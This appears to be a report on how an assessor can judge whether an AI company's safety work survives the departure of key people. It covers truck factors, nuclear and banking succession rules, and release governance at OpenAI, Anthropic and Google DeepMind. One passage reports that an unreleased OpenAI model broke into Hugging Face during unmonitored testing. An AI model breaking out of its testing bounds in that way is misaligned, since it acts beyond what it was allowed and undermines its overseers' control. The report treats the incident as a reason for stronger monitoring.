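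Suppose one developer created a file and then changed it 10 times, a second changed it 20 times, and a third changed it twice. They score about 5.0, 5.7 and 2.5. To count as an author, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. Only the first two qualify. The weights come from an earlier experiment with only seven professional Java developers, although its researchers reported that the weights also worked in other projects.

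Step 5 each time picks the person whose departure would cause the largest immediate loss, so it may miss a smaller group whose departure would do the same damage. Checking every possible group would avoid this but quickly becomes impractical. In *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors*, Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira (2017) ran an older, exhaustive algorithm on 35 projects. After three days, it had finished for only one, which had 21 contributors.

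#### How often projects depend on one or two people

*What is the Truck Factor of Popular GitHub Applications?* (Avelino, Valente and Hora, 2015) applied an early version of the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found a truck factor of one in 34% of the projects and two in another 30%.

For the 2016 paper, Avelino and colleagues asked the projects' developers whether the results were right, and got answers from 67 projects. In 84% of the usable answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself. Version history therefore worked better for identifying important people than for estimating how many of them a project could lose and still continue.

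A low truck factor matters because key developers do leave. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) followed 1,932 popular projects, recalculating the truck factor for each year. They counted a developer as gone if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By that rule, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because newcomers took over, and in 86% of those cases there was only one newcomer. Many of the surviving projects may therefore have depended on one person again.

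Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects and got a much worse result. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those had found a new key developer. The results probably differ mainly because the studies chose projects differently. The 2019 study started from the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages and dropped any whose owners had labeled them unmaintained. Nourry and colleagues accepted any project with at least 20 bookmarks from users, 10 contributors and two years of history.

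Neither survival rate is a forecast for an AI company. Most open-source developers are volunteers whom nobody has to replace, whereas a company can pay a successor. But a stranger can rescue an open project because anyone can read its code, and few people outside an AI company have seen its tests. The people who rescued projects in the 2019 study said their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code, and a new head of evaluations could easily face both.

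Dependence on one or two people is normal, even in software that thousands of others rely on, and this finding does carry over to AI companies. The encryption library OpenSSL had a single maintainer until 2014, when two-thirds of all web servers used it. An assessor should expect some tasks with a coverage of one at any AI company, and should question a company more closely if it reports none.

### What authorship records miss

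An assessor with access to a company's version history could run the algorithm on its evaluation software, but the result would probably leave out some of the people who matter most. In *Measuring Software Resilience Using Socially Aware Truck Factor Estimation*, Butler, O'Keeffe and Dash (2025) point out that long-serving developers often stop writing code and start directing other people's work. Their knowledge then shows up in discussions and reviews, which the authorship score ignores.

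Butler and colleagues built an alternative method from records of who reviewed, assigned or commented on whose work. It treats the people with the most connections in those records as key. They tested it on a few dozen projects whose developers had already said who the key people were. Its median score was 0.8, the best of the four methods they compared, on a scale where 1 means identifying every key person and nobody else. But in a quarter of the projects, fewer than half of the people it identified were key. It was also slightly worse than Avelino's method at estimating the truck factor itself, especially for projects with one key developer, where there was little interaction to analyze.

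The method can be applied to a safety team by asking members in interviews whom they go to when a result makes no sense. Suppose B and C both run capability evaluations but take every strange result to A. The records don't show that they depend on her, and she may not have touched the test code for two years. But neither B nor C can do the task without her, so its true coverage is one person.

Wheeler goes further, concluding that the truck factor and all similar measures are now invalid and that no adjustment to the authorship score can repair them. When an AI system writes code and a person accepts it, the version history can name that person as the author whether or not she studied the code.

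That goes further than his argument supports. Someone may be recorded as the author of work they don't understand at all, but authorship could still make understanding more likely, and Wheeler doesn't measure how weak the link has become. He does make a testable prediction that some systems with a healthy truck factor but little real understanding behind them will have failures in incident handling that the truck factor doesn't predict. Until someone tests this, an assessor can use a version history to find names for the table, but she should check each one against the standard of proof above.

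### Why the usual threshold flatters a safety team

With tasks in place of files, the invented company's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave more than half of its six tasks, meaning at least four, uncovered. In the coverage table, the smallest such group is A, B, C, F and H, so the truck factor is five.

The shortcut in Avelino's algorithm gives six. It first removes A, who covers four tasks, and then B, D and E, who cover two each. That leaves only release recommendations and misuse safeguards with nobody, so it has to remove two more people. An assessor doesn't need the shortcut for a list this short. There are only 15 ways to choose four tasks out of six, so she can count the people who cover each set by hand. Even with 20 tasks, a computer can check every set almost instantly.

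If A alone resigns, the company can still test its next model but has nobody who can recommend whether to release it, even though five is a high truck factor for a team of eight.

The threshold of half is an assumption about software. If a project's developers still understand most of the files, they can often keep it going while somebody learns the rest. Doing one safety task well doesn't make up for losing another, because even excellent incident response can't replace the recommendation that might have prevented the incident.

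The truck factor is also easy to inflate. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of 250 for Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, because thousands of outsiders had each contributed a small installation recipe. Without the folder of recipes, it fell to two. Suppose the invented company adds four routine chores to its table, such as archiving test logs, which all eight people can do. More than half of the tasks now means at least six of ten, and six would go uncovered only if the entire team left. This raises the truck factor from five to eight, even though losing A would do as much harm as before.

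With so few tasks, the exact stopping rule affects the truck factor. Avelino's original algorithm stops only when more than half the files have no author, whereas the restatement by Ferreira and colleagues stops as soon as half have none. The difference is trivial with thousands of files. With six tasks, the departure of A, F and H is enough under the restated rule, and the truck factor drops from five to three.

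A better single figure for a safety team is the lowest coverage of any task, which here is one. However, nearly every organization would get the same figure, so it would not distinguish a company where only one person can recommend against a release from a company where only one person can format a system card. The assessor should therefore name the weak tasks next to the figure and leave their relative importance to the scoring.

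### Rating posts by the risk of losing them

Nuclear operators need to know who is essential before anyone resigns, and they have two methods that go beyond counting. One comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments and operators on nuclear safety. Its *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) has managers rate each employee twice on a scale from 1 to 5.

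The first rating measures how soon the person is likely to leave, from 5 if she is expected to leave this year or next to 1 if she is expected to leave in the sixth year or later. The second measures how hard she would be to replace. It is 5 if her knowledge is critical and undocumented, no replacement is ready, and training one would take three to five years. It is 3 if her knowledge is documented or colleagues have it, and a recruit could learn the job in one to two years. It is 1 if the company could easily hire someone who already has the skills. Managers multiply the two ratings and should act immediately if the result is 20 or more.

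Multiplying the ratings can hide a serious weakness. If A is irreplaceable and expects to leave this year, she scores 25. If she doesn't expect to leave for six years, she scores 5, in the lowest band, though she is just as irreplaceable. The IAEA partly corrects for this by telling operators to prepare a plan for anyone rated 5 for difficulty of replacement, because people may leave unexpectedly.

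Most departures at an AI company are unexpected. Nuclear operators can predict many of theirs from employees' ages, but an AI researcher may resign at thirty with two weeks' notice. An assessor should therefore assume that anyone could leave this year and rank people only by how hard they would be to replace. The training times should also be changed to reflect whether a replacement could be ready before the next major model.

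The IAEA also warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique and critical knowledge, so it wants the management team to review the ratings together and correct them. This warning applies well beyond nuclear power. A brilliant AI safety evaluator should get a low rating for unique and critical knowledge if she has three colleagues who can do her work competently.

The same publication has a table much like the one above, except that it compares the number of people available for each skill with the number the operator needs. In its example, a unit needs two people for licensing work and has three, but two of them will move to other jobs within six months, leaving the unit one person short.

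The IAEA also recommends assuming that each person covers only one skill and treating any other skills as a reserve. By this stricter count, the invented company has just enough people to do all its work at once. A makes the release recommendation, F monitors the agents, H maintains the framework, and the other five share the remaining three tasks. A's name appears in four rows, but in a busy week she can be counted in only one of them. If F falls ill in the week of a launch, A has to do two jobs.

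### Controlling changes to safety posts

The UK's method starts from the Nuclear Baseline described earlier and controls changes to the organization before they happen. The Safety Directors Forum says the baseline should describe a fully capable organization, not just the smallest crew that could shut the plant down safely. An AI company's table should likewise show how many people each task needs when an incident happens during a launch, rather than in a quiet month.

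A condition in every operator's license gives the baseline legal force. ONR's *LC 36* (2026), a guide for inspectors, reproduces the condition's text. An operator must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify the change by its importance to safety, and document why it is safe. The regulator can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator may not resume it without the regulator's consent.

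Inspectors also look for what ONR calls "salami slicing," in which an operator makes a large change through a series of small ones. Suppose the invented company moves F to a product team in March and decides in May not to replace H, who has retired. Each decision looks minor and leaves every task covered, but together they leave three of the six tasks dependent on A.

Merging two posts would trigger this process, but replacing one qualified person with another normally doesn't, because a separate license condition covers individual competence. OpenAI reportedly gave its departing safety head's role to an executive in charge of both research and safety, which is the kind of change a British nuclear operator would have had to assess in writing beforehand. ONR also applies the rule to boards and executives, because a change in their knowledge or membership can affect safety throughout the organization.

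An AI company could adopt most of this without waiting for a regulator. Before a planned reorganization took effect, the company would recount every row in the table that it affects. A company can't halt a resignation, so it would have to do that recount afterwards. ONR expects a formal risk assessment for absences of more than four weeks. That threshold may be too long for an AI company, which could test and release a model in that time. A safer rule would be to assess any absence that overlaps with a planned release.

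### When the tasks change every few months

Safety tasks change faster at an AI company than at a reactor, so a coverage table from January may describe work that no longer matters by summer. ONR has a milder version of this problem with power stations under construction, where the work changes between stages. It accepts a series of baselines instead of a single fixed one, and suggests "hold points" at which the operator confirms that it has the right skills before starting the next stage.

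The release of a major model is the natural hold point for an AI company. ONR expects a nuclear operator to review its baseline at least once a year, and more often if the organization is changing quickly. An AI company that releases a major model every three months but reviews its baseline only once a year would miss most of the changes.

Rows last longer if they describe the question a task has to answer, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company can then replace the test every few months and keep the row. The names in a row should expire sooner than the row itself. B stays if she tested the latest model, or perhaps the one before, and drops out if her experience is with a method the company no longer uses, even if she still works there.

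Between recounts, the company can track simpler figures. The Safety Directors Forum's suggestions include the number of roles that depend on one person, the number of vacancies, and the number of staff with less than a year or two in their role. If any of these rises, the company has reason to do the next recount sooner.

Because tasks change often, a coverage of one may also mean that the task is new. Whoever invents a test is usually the only person who can run it at first, so a company that looks hard for new dangers will always have some tasks that only one person can do. A company that keeps reusing old tests may have better coverage but be less safe. The assessor should therefore record when each task first appeared and when a second person learned to do it. If the biology test still depends on its inventor two major models later, the company has had time to train someone else but hasn't.

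## Testing whether safety decisions belong to an office or to a person

In the invented company above, A is the only person who can recommend whether to release a model. Training B to write the same recommendation would raise coverage to two, but an assessor still wouldn't know whether anyone would act on B's advice. If the executives accept A's advice because the company's rules give her post a say, B will inherit that say with the job. If they accept it because they have trusted her for ten years, her influence will leave with her.

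### Seven questions about a release

The assessor should pick one decision, usually the release of a major model, and ask about it in this order:

1. Who recommends what to do?
2. Who decides?
3. Who can block the release?
4. Who can overrule any of these people?
5. To whom does each of them report?
6. Who appoints them, and who can dismiss them?
7. Who acts when one of the posts is empty?

Managers should answer with a job title, then add the name of the person who currently holds it. If a manager can give only a name, that suggests the decision belongs to the person rather than the office.

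To find out whether the person in a post can block a launch or only recommend against it, the assessor can ask what happens if she stays silent. If the launch goes ahead on schedule, she can only recommend. Reporting lines and appointments also matter, because someone with a veto may hesitate to use it against the executive who sets her pay and can replace her.

### OpenAI: a committee that advises

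OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) answers most of these questions in a one-page appendix. The main committee it describes is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, which reviews test results before a release. "Leadership" in the table means the chief executive or someone they designate.

| Question | Answer in version 2 of the framework |
|---|---|
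| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose chair has the last word within it |
| Who decides? | Leadership |
| Who can block? | Nobody below leadership |
| Who can overrule? | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision |
| To whom do they report? | The group to leadership, and leadership to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms; no rule on dismissal |
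| Who acts if a post is empty? | No rule |

The appendix states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice. If all the group's members resigned, leadership could approve a release the same day without breaking that rule.

One strength of the arrangement is that members serve fixed terms and the chair is supposed to rotate, so its advisory work shouldn't depend heavily on any one of them. But the chief executive has the power to act on the advice, and the board may be able to reverse a decision only after users already have the model.

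The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. That would give the group a veto instead of an advisory role, but leadership would still choose its members every year and could replace them if they used the veto too often. The change would work better if the board's committee appointed the chair and had to approve any dismissal.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer one makes two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance. That responsibility stays in place no matter who leaves, but an outsider still can't tell from it who would stop a launch.

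The same document does list posts whose holders can propose changes to it, including the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness. Within about two months, the head of safety was reportedly leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also reported that the company had divided the preparedness team's work among senior staff in other teams, an account OpenAI disputes. An assessor should ask who holds those two titles now and, if nobody does, who inherited the right to propose changes. Although that right is small, the question is easy to answer and shows whether anyone keeps track of who holds it.

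#### Changes since August 2026

The older framework is due for replacement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI no longer considers it a good fit for the systems it is building. The company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards in late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the old framework's categories of danger. An assessor in December 2026 therefore has to work from version 2 and expect some of the answers to change.

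One new rule at OpenAI already gives whoever is on duty the authority to make a safety decision. The company introduced it after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Under the new rule, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity."

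This right doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, and under it, doubt is a reason to stop. But "expected to" is weaker than "must." The assessor should also find out who can restart the activity and whether that person needs the safety team's agreement.

### Anthropic: an officer, a board and a trust

Anthropic has given more power to a single post. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. This is closer to a power to block than anything the Safety Advisory Group has, since a launch that needs approval should wait for it. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer belonged with the people who take the risks or with those who check them. The duty to approve also doesn't settle what happens if the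 chief executive disagrees.

Anthropic's post of Responsible Scaling Officer has changed hands at least once, in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders of the company, which makes the handover less informative, because a founder can probably get a launch delayed whatever his title. A successor who had joined as an ordinary employee would be a much better test.

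Version 3.0 gave the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, a say in some decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that both must approve going ahead when the case for it rests partly on "marginal risk," the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible. Neither body depends on a single person, but whoever classifies a decision as resting on marginal risk controls whether the board and the trust get a vote. An assessor should ask which post has that responsibility.

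Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest. Some of the revisions affected governance, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes governance and review among the policy changes since the previous report. A decision right that a company can rewrite every few weeks is only as secure as the procedure for rewriting it, so the seven questions apply to that procedure too, beginning with who proposes a revision and who can refuse it.

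### Google DeepMind: no identifiable veto

The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. For example, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, but joined them with "and/or," so a reader can't tell which of the three has to agree.

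Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve companies, even though it got at least half marks for describing how it makes release decisions. DeepMind may well have a firm internal rule about who can stop a launch. But outsiders don't know which post has that power, so they can't tell whether a departure has left it empty.

### Officers, committees and auditors at twelve companies

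Few of the other companies do better. In the same study, Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, three companies scored 25% for something similar, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff outside the safety team check whether the company follows its own procedures. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%.

OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee and 0% for an executive risk officer, whereas Anthropic scored 75% for its officer and 10% for an advisory committee. OpenAI's committee can therefore keep advising after a member leaves, but the company is free to ignore its advice. Anthropic's officer had stronger powers, but a single resignation could leave no one to exercise them.

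The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 75%, a gap of 55 points, compared with 22 to 33 points in the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risks still have to be invented. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores in governance than elsewhere. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for a management committee of its chief responsible AI officer, two other risk managers and its top lawyer. A richer competitor could set up a similar committee within weeks, although the score shows only that G42 has described one.

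### What the law requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on responsibility. Companies that sign it agree to assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that it works. The Code allows several arrangements and describes one that is presumed sufficient. In that arrangement, a board committee or independent body oversees the risks, and an executive who doesn't also run research or product development supports and monitors their management.

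An executive in charge of both research and safety, like the one OpenAI reportedly appointed in July 2026, couldn't fill that last role. The company could still comply by giving the role to someone else or showing that another arrangement is adequate.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do, but it doesn't require them to name a responsible officer. A company may have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought that law much closer to California's.

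Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires a company to tell a regulator when a responsible person leaves. Companies do have to report changes to the framework. OpenAI, for example, promises in its governance framework to publish material updates within 30 days, with reasons, so outsiders might learn if it abolished a post that the framework mentions. But if OpenAI left the post empty for six months, the text would stay the same and there would be nothing to publish.

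### How banks and investment funds deal with departures

Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager at a British bank to have a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank to keep a map showing how these fit together and who reports to whom. The regulator approves people before they take up the most senior posts, and the bank must notify the regulator when they leave. When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can also take action against the manager responsible for that area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

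The bank must also take reasonable steps to give a new manager the information the job requires, and many banks have the departing manager write a handover note. A departing head of AI safety could list the launches she had questioned, the safeguards that product teams still had to deliver, any exemptions she had granted, and the test results she didn't trust. Her successor would then at least know which issues were unresolved.

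The regime has traditionally let a stand-in cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without approval. That is three times ONR's four-week threshold, and even four weeks may be too long for an AI company. A stricter version would require the company to name the stand-in in advance and give her the same power to block as the person she replaces.

Private investment funds use a harsher remedy. Their investors often commit money because they trust two or three managers, so the contract may contain a key-person clause. If the named managers leave, the fund must stop making new investments until its investors agree on how to continue. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents such investors, recommends in its *Principles 3.0* (2019) that this suspension be automatic and become permanent unless the investors vote to lift it within 180 days.

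An AI company could adopt a similar rule: if its safety officer left, it would release no major model until the board had approved a successor. The rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Because a vacancy would hold up major releases, the company would have a strong reason to prepare a successor early. The rule would also give the officer considerable bargaining power, and a company that disliked this might appoint someone compliant who was unlikely to leave. The rule therefore makes sense only if someone other than the chief executive has to approve the appointment.

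### NASA's safety office before the Columbia accident

Even good answers to all seven questions don't guarantee that an office has power. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office whose head would report directly to the agency's top official and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but in February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch.

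The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) concluded that NASA had never given the office the authority the earlier commission intended. Safety staff still depended on funding from the programs and space centers they were supposed to check. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses, so in meetings managers nearly always had more information than they did.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers never obtained them. Safety staff attended the discussions but were mostly passive. The investigators also found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, instead of the usual requirement to prove it was safe.

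The office would have looked strong on an organization chart, with a senior head who reported directly to top leadership. An assessor of an AI company should therefore ask who controls the safety team's budget and computing power, whether the team can run its own tests without help from the team that built the model, and what happens when the results are unclear. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, decides both whether to release a model and what resources go to work under the Preparedness Framework. The 30-minute rule for alarms handles unclear results better, because the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe.

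### Has the office blocked something costly?

The best practical test of an office is whether it has blocked something the company badly wanted, and has done so under more than one holder. A two-day delay to a minor update proves little. The assessor needs a case in which the company lost something such as a launch date or several weeks of computing time, and records from before the decision showing that the office asked for the block. Without those records, a company could delay a model for technical reasons and credit the safety office afterwards.

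A's successes could be due to the power of her office or to her personal influence, so the first serious argument involving her successor, B, is more informative than A's whole career. Suppose the assessor considers the two explanations equally likely, and guesses that a successor with a serious objection would win 80% of the time if the power belongs to the office and 20% of the time if it belonged to A. If B wins a costly argument, the probability that the power belongs to the office rises from 50% to 80%. If B loses, it falls to 20%. If B wins and the next successor, C, later wins another, it rises to about 94%. These figures are based on rough guesses.

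Some offices will never have faced a case like this. Their authority is untested, which is different from having failed. The assessor can look for smaller refusals instead, such as turning down a request to skip a test, and give them less weight.

OpenAI's decisions of August 2026 illustrate how hard it is to apply the test from outside. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

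This was clearly expensive, but The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the chief executive may have acted alone after an embarrassing break-in. The framework calls for halting further development of a model at the highest level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls and let work that met them continue. Somebody must have judged those controls sufficient, and an assessor would want to know which post that person held. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached the critical level, so the caution was justified whoever made the decision. OpenAI also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month, according to Reuters.

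In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. A pause like this could cost a great deal, so it is good evidence that Amodei is willing to accept that cost. It is much weaker evidence of the Responsible Scaling Officer's power, because the officer may have demanded the pause, agreed to it or only heard about it. If Amodei left next year, outsiders wouldn't know whether the officer could bring about another pause.

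### When the chief executive's support matters more

A skeptic could object that a safety team's formal rights hardly matter if the chief executive supports the team, and are useless if he doesn't. OpenAI's history supports this objection. In November 2023, its board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If a board can't enforce a decision as basic as who runs the company, a safety officer with a clause in a policy document is unlikely to prevail against a determined chief executive.

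A chief executive's past behavior is probably a better predictor of whether a company will delay its next launch than its organization chart. But the chief executive's support for safety is lost when they leave or change their mind, so a measure of what remains after key people go has to treat the chief executive as one of those people.

Formal rights are most useful when the chief executive's support is weakening. If the safety officer's approval is required, a chief executive who wants to go ahead without it has to overrule her openly or change the policy. Either step leaves a record that directors can question, and employees can report a specific breach instead of a general worry. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A new chief executive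 may not be willing, so the requirement has to exist before he arrives.

The assessor should ask for an example of a launch that the chief executive wanted and the safety office stopped. If the company can't provide one, she should assume that the office's power depends on the chief executive, and reassess the office as soon as he is replaced.

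## Testing whether successors can do the work

The right to stop a launch is of little use to B if she can't tell which launches to stop. A may have spent years learning that, so an assessor needs to find out how much of A's knowledge would remain at the company after she left. Software engineers developed a scale for answering a similar question more than thirty years ago.

### Five levels of maturity

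In 1986, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing a way for the US government to judge the companies that wrote its software. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting five levels. At the lowest level, success depends on individual effort. A capable manager may resist pressure to take shortcuts, but her influence disappears when she leaves. An organization at this level can still do excellent work, so an assessor has to look at how it got its results to recognize it.

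The table translates each level into what she might see in a company's dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Level | A software organization | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on who they are | The lead evaluator chooses tasks and settings afresh for each model and keeps her reasons in her head |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers plan and track projects well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar ones | The team can rerun its last tests on a similar model, but the biology and cyber testers each work in their own way |
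| 3. Defined | Everyone uses one documented process, adapts it to each project and gets training in it | All testers learn the same written procedure and record where and why they depart from it |
| 4. Managed | The organization measures its process and keeps results within set limits | The company knows how much a score varies when different people run the same test, and investigates anything outside that range |
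| 5. Optimizing | The organization looks for the causes of defects and tries out improvements | When users find a dangerous ability that the tests missed, the team works out why and changes the procedure |

A company that wants to survive the loss of its lead evaluator should aim for at least Level 3, where training in a common procedure lets other people learn the work before they need it. At Level 4, the company learns how much scores vary between testers. Without knowing this, it can't tell whether a successor's odd result comes from the model or from the successor.

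The levels describe what people do, which may differ from what the manual tells them to do. Paulk and colleagues write that immature organizations drop their procedures in a crisis and cut back on reviews and testing when a project runs late. An assessor should therefore judge a company by its most rushed release of the past year. Moving up a level is also slow. The model's designers, who had large government contractors in mind, expected the step from Level 1 to Level 2 to take up to several years and each later step about two. A small evaluation team can probably move faster, but it can't move up a level during a departing employee's two-week notice period.

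### Why good records aren't enough

Even careful instructions leave things out. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could, so it can't be passed on through documents alone.

The definition comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the study. One designer tried to put the necessary judgement into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic." Even if they knew the physics, new designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. They learned by working alongside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their designs.

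The designers had a motive for saying this, since some of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that experience couldn't be replaced. MacKenzie advises readers to take their testimony "with a pinch of salt" and turns to the historical record. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi add in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

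Much of the Soviet delay came from having to build an entire industry to produce plutonium, which had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. But Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

A later experiment at Livermore, however, suggests that able newcomers can work out more for themselves than experts tend to think. In the 1960s the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. They succeeded, at least on paper, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But the work took them almost three years, and an AI company may have three months before its next major model.

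#### Fogbank

The United States later had trouble remaking a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed a new supply in the 2000s. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, NNSA spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Fox News quoted GAO's explanation that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

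The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a think tank in Washington, blamed bad management instead, because NNSA had a plan for reducing this risk but hadn't carried it out properly. The two explanations are compatible, and NNSA acknowledged in its reply, on the center's website, that retirements made the restart harder. An assessor who finds a succession plan at an AI company should therefore ask what the company has done to carry it out.

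Better records might not have helped NNSA. Los Alamos eventually traced the problem to an impurity that one of the ingredients had contained in the 1980s, a finding summarized in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. Modern cleaning methods removed the impurity, and Fogbank didn't work without it. The original workers never recorded this because they didn't know Fogbank depended on the impurity.

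The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) uses the term "unrecognized knowledge" for cases such as when one scientist picks up a habit from another during a visit without either of them realizing that it matters. An AI evaluator may have such habits too. Suppose evaluator A always reruns a task when the model's tools crash, and thinks of this as ordinary tidiness. A's successor, B, follows the written instructions, which don't mention crashes, and counts each crash as a failure by the model. The model then seems less dangerous than it is, and B could not learn why from the record.

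#### How fast skills fade

An organization can also forget how to do things it no longer practises. Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple estimated the speed in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), a study of 36 pizza stores with 10 owners. Stores made pizzas more cheaply as they gained experience, but recent experience helped more than old experience. The researchers described a store's stock of experience K in week t as:

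K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

Here q is the number of pizzas the store made that week, and λ is the share of its experience that the store keeps from one week to the next. A store that forgot nothing would have a λ of 1. The estimate was about 0.83, which means that a store that stopped making pizzas would keep less than half of its experience after a month and about a tenth after three months. Stores also learned from other stores, but only from those with the same owner.

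Staff turnover in fast food is high, and the formula can't separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of people forgetting, so nobody should apply the 0.83 figure to an AI company. But the study suggests that an assessor should worry most about tasks that staff seldom perform, such as responding to a serious incident, and that a company can't rely on a test it passed two years ago.

### Whether set procedures soften the loss

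Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain to test whether turnover does less harm where managers insist on standard procedures. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. This negative effect was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the procedures, but rising turnover had no negative effect on performance in stores whose managers enforced them.

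This result is encouraging for anyone building institutional capacity, but it is a correlation. Nobody assigned managers to stores at random, and a manager who enforces procedures may also be better at hiring and training. Most people who leave a shop are also much easier to replace than a lead evaluator. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. That covers running an existing evaluation on a new model, but not inventing an evaluation for a danger nobody has tested for.

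Procedures also seem able to offset only a limited amount of turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) examined 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with strict rules, performance improved with a little turnover and got worse with a lot. A good handbook may help a safety team cope with one resignation but not with five at once.

### Four tests

In each of these tests, the company does some safety work without the person it normally relies on. An assessor with access can watch the test, and others can ask the company for the dated record of it.

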